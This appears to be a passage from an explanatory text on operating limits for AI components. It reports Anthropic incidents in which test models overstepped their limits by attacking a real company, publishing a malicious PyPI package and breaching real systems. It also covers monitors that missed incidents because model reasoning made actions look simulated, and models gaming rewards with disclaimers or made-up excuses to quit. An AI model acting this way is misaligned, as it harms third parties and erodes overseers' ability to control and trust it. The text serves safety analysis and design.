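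Anthropic had told the model in every prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet connection open, and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target in four runs of one exercise, and attacked a real company with the same name. It gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
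- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

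In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 runs had missed.

In ODD terms, "no internet access" was a limit on one parameter. Anthropic stated the limit, but nothing enforced it and nobody checked it before the runs. A short program, requiring no machine learning or understanding of the model, could have tried to contact an outside address at the start of each run and cancelled the run if it got a reply.

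The false statement may also have made the problem harder for the models to detect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) addresses this with new rules for test partners, which require instructions such as "You should not access the internet" in place of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the claim is false and the model has to work out what else might be false, but the instruction still applies. Partners must also verify the isolation before every evaluation, state which systems are in scope, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and monitor each run as it happens.

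In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic still believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented the incidents, but fixing only the network would not change how the models behave the next time a limit on them fails.

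### Why the model cannot monitor its own limits

A capable model may not notice when it has left its operating domain. Anthropic tested this by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model clearly identified such signs in its written reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so after a long run of work on the task.

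Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55% when there was one step in between, and in 40% when there were three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A limit that appears only in the opening prompt may therefore have little effect hundreds of steps later.

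These were offensive exercises, run without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the percentages don't apply to a maintenance assistant. In a simulated version of the exercise, newer models took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about those figures too, partly because the models' output correctly described the exercise as a simulation. The results still justify requiring a check outside the model, for the same reason that one of the sign detector's checks should use none of the network's own values.

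### What replaces "unlike the training data"

OOD detection usually compares an input with the training data. The airline's developer can seldom do this for a general-purpose model, because the model's maker may not disclose the data, and access over the internet rarely includes the internal values that feature-based methods need. Even with full access, the comparison would be of limited use, because the training text is so varied that a request to repair a brake, which the assistant should refuse, probably resembles some of it closely.

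The developer can instead check whether an input or action is outside the declared task. This is easier in one respect, because people can write examples of forbidden requests and train a classifier on both permitted and forbidden ones. Image detectors generally lack examples of what they have to reject.

Anthropic tested several monitors of this kind on the records of the three main incidents. One, from its programming product Claude Code, judges each action before it happens and blocks any that look dangerous. Another reviews records afterwards.

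| Model in the incident | Actions the live monitor would have blocked | Result of the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The later review missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same change would have made the review less effective for the internal model, since the monitor flagged nothing without that model's own comments. A developer could run the review with and without the model's reasoning and investigate a flag from either version.

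The share of blocked actions also strongly affects how soon the user is asked to step in. A blocked agent can try something else, and the live monitor alerts the user only after three blocks in a row. If blocks were independent, three in a row would take about seven actions at a block rate of 66%, but about 3,100 at a rate of 7%. Real blocks tend to cluster because Mythos 5 often retried similar actions, which makes three in a row more likely.

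These results give detection rates for three known incidents but no matching false-alarm rates, and by the standard of the sign detector's requirements a developer needs both. Anthropic does not use the live monitor in its security tests because it would raise too many flags there. Its newest monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of incident.

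The developer can also compare inputs with the evaluation set, which is available even when the training data are not. This is arguably the better comparison for any learned component, because the evidence of how the component behaves comes from the tests. Anthropic's tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. A program that measured text similarity would probably have missed the difference, because the prompts looked like those of any other exercise. The differences were in the network and in whether the task could be solved. The description of a tested condition therefore has to include the state of the tools and the environment as well as the text.

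### Abstention as a requirement

Unlike the sign detector, a language model can output "I don't know" or stop and request help, and the developer can require this when the model is uncertain. This is called abstention, and like an alarm, it needs two limits.

Suppose the developer tests two models on 1,000 questions about camera maintenance, with these invented results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are wrong |
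|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 180 | 120 | 20% |
| Model B | 600 | 40 | 360 | 6% |

Model A can answer more questions correctly, but Model B is probably the better choice for the assistant, because a wrong work order could leave a camera misaligned, while a declined question delays a mechanic by a few minutes. If the requirement limited only wrong answers, a model that declined every question would meet it. The requirement should therefore also limit how often the model declines questions it could have answered correctly. Testers can estimate this by making the model answer the questions it declined.

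Training can also distort abstention. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after finding signs that it was exploiting flaws in its rewards. Among other things, the model had been adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. When Anthropic later examined the training of Mythos 5, it found that the model had made up an excuse to give up in about 19% of the episodes flagged for biased reasoning. A model can therefore hedge or decline more often without getting better at judging what it knows, so testers have to check whether it abstains on the right questions.

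For agents, abstention includes stopping partway through a task. The internal research model did this when it recognised that its target was real, and in July Anthropic considered that encouraging. In most later replays from points in the same run, the model continued the attack, which suggested that the stop may have been luck. A single good decision is therefore weak evidence that an agent meets a requirement to stop. Because these models' output can vary between runs, a test has to repeat each situation many times, which is unnecessary for a frozen image network.

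### Whether the categories carry over

So far, regulators have mainly asked general questions about such components. In September 2026, EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual AI conference. The same paper contains a rule of thumb that fits the maintenance assistant well. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

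The mechanic's approval would count as independent verification only if the mechanic inspects the camera or the original alarm, rather than just reading a fluent work order and signing it. EASA warns that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

There is a strong case for keeping the six headings for a component this narrow, because the developer can state its task, limit its tools, record every action and measure its errors against the decisions of experienced mechanics. Data requirements apply to the evaluation set instead of the training set, which the developer doesn't control. The contract with the model's supplier also has to keep the model version fixed, because an unannounced update would replace the component the developer tested.

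Sceptics can object that these requirements limit the assistant's permissions but not the model itself. OpenAI does not claim that anyone can write down everything that matters about a model's behaviour, and Anthropic describes building tests that represent how a system behaves in use as an open research problem. The objection is weaker for the maintenance assistant, because a model that can only write drafts can do limited harm. It is much stronger for an agent that browses the web, sends email and spends money for anyone who asks. Such an agent is useful because of the permissions that a cautious developer would remove.

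The difference is clearest in the safety requirement. The airline can sample last year's alarms, test the assistant on them and estimate how many work orders in 1,000 will be wrong. The supplier of a general agent can also sample past use. Anthropic, for example, searched about 481 million records after the incidents. But people keep finding new uses for such an agent, and some will be looking for its failures, so an error rate measured on last year's requests may not hold for next year's.
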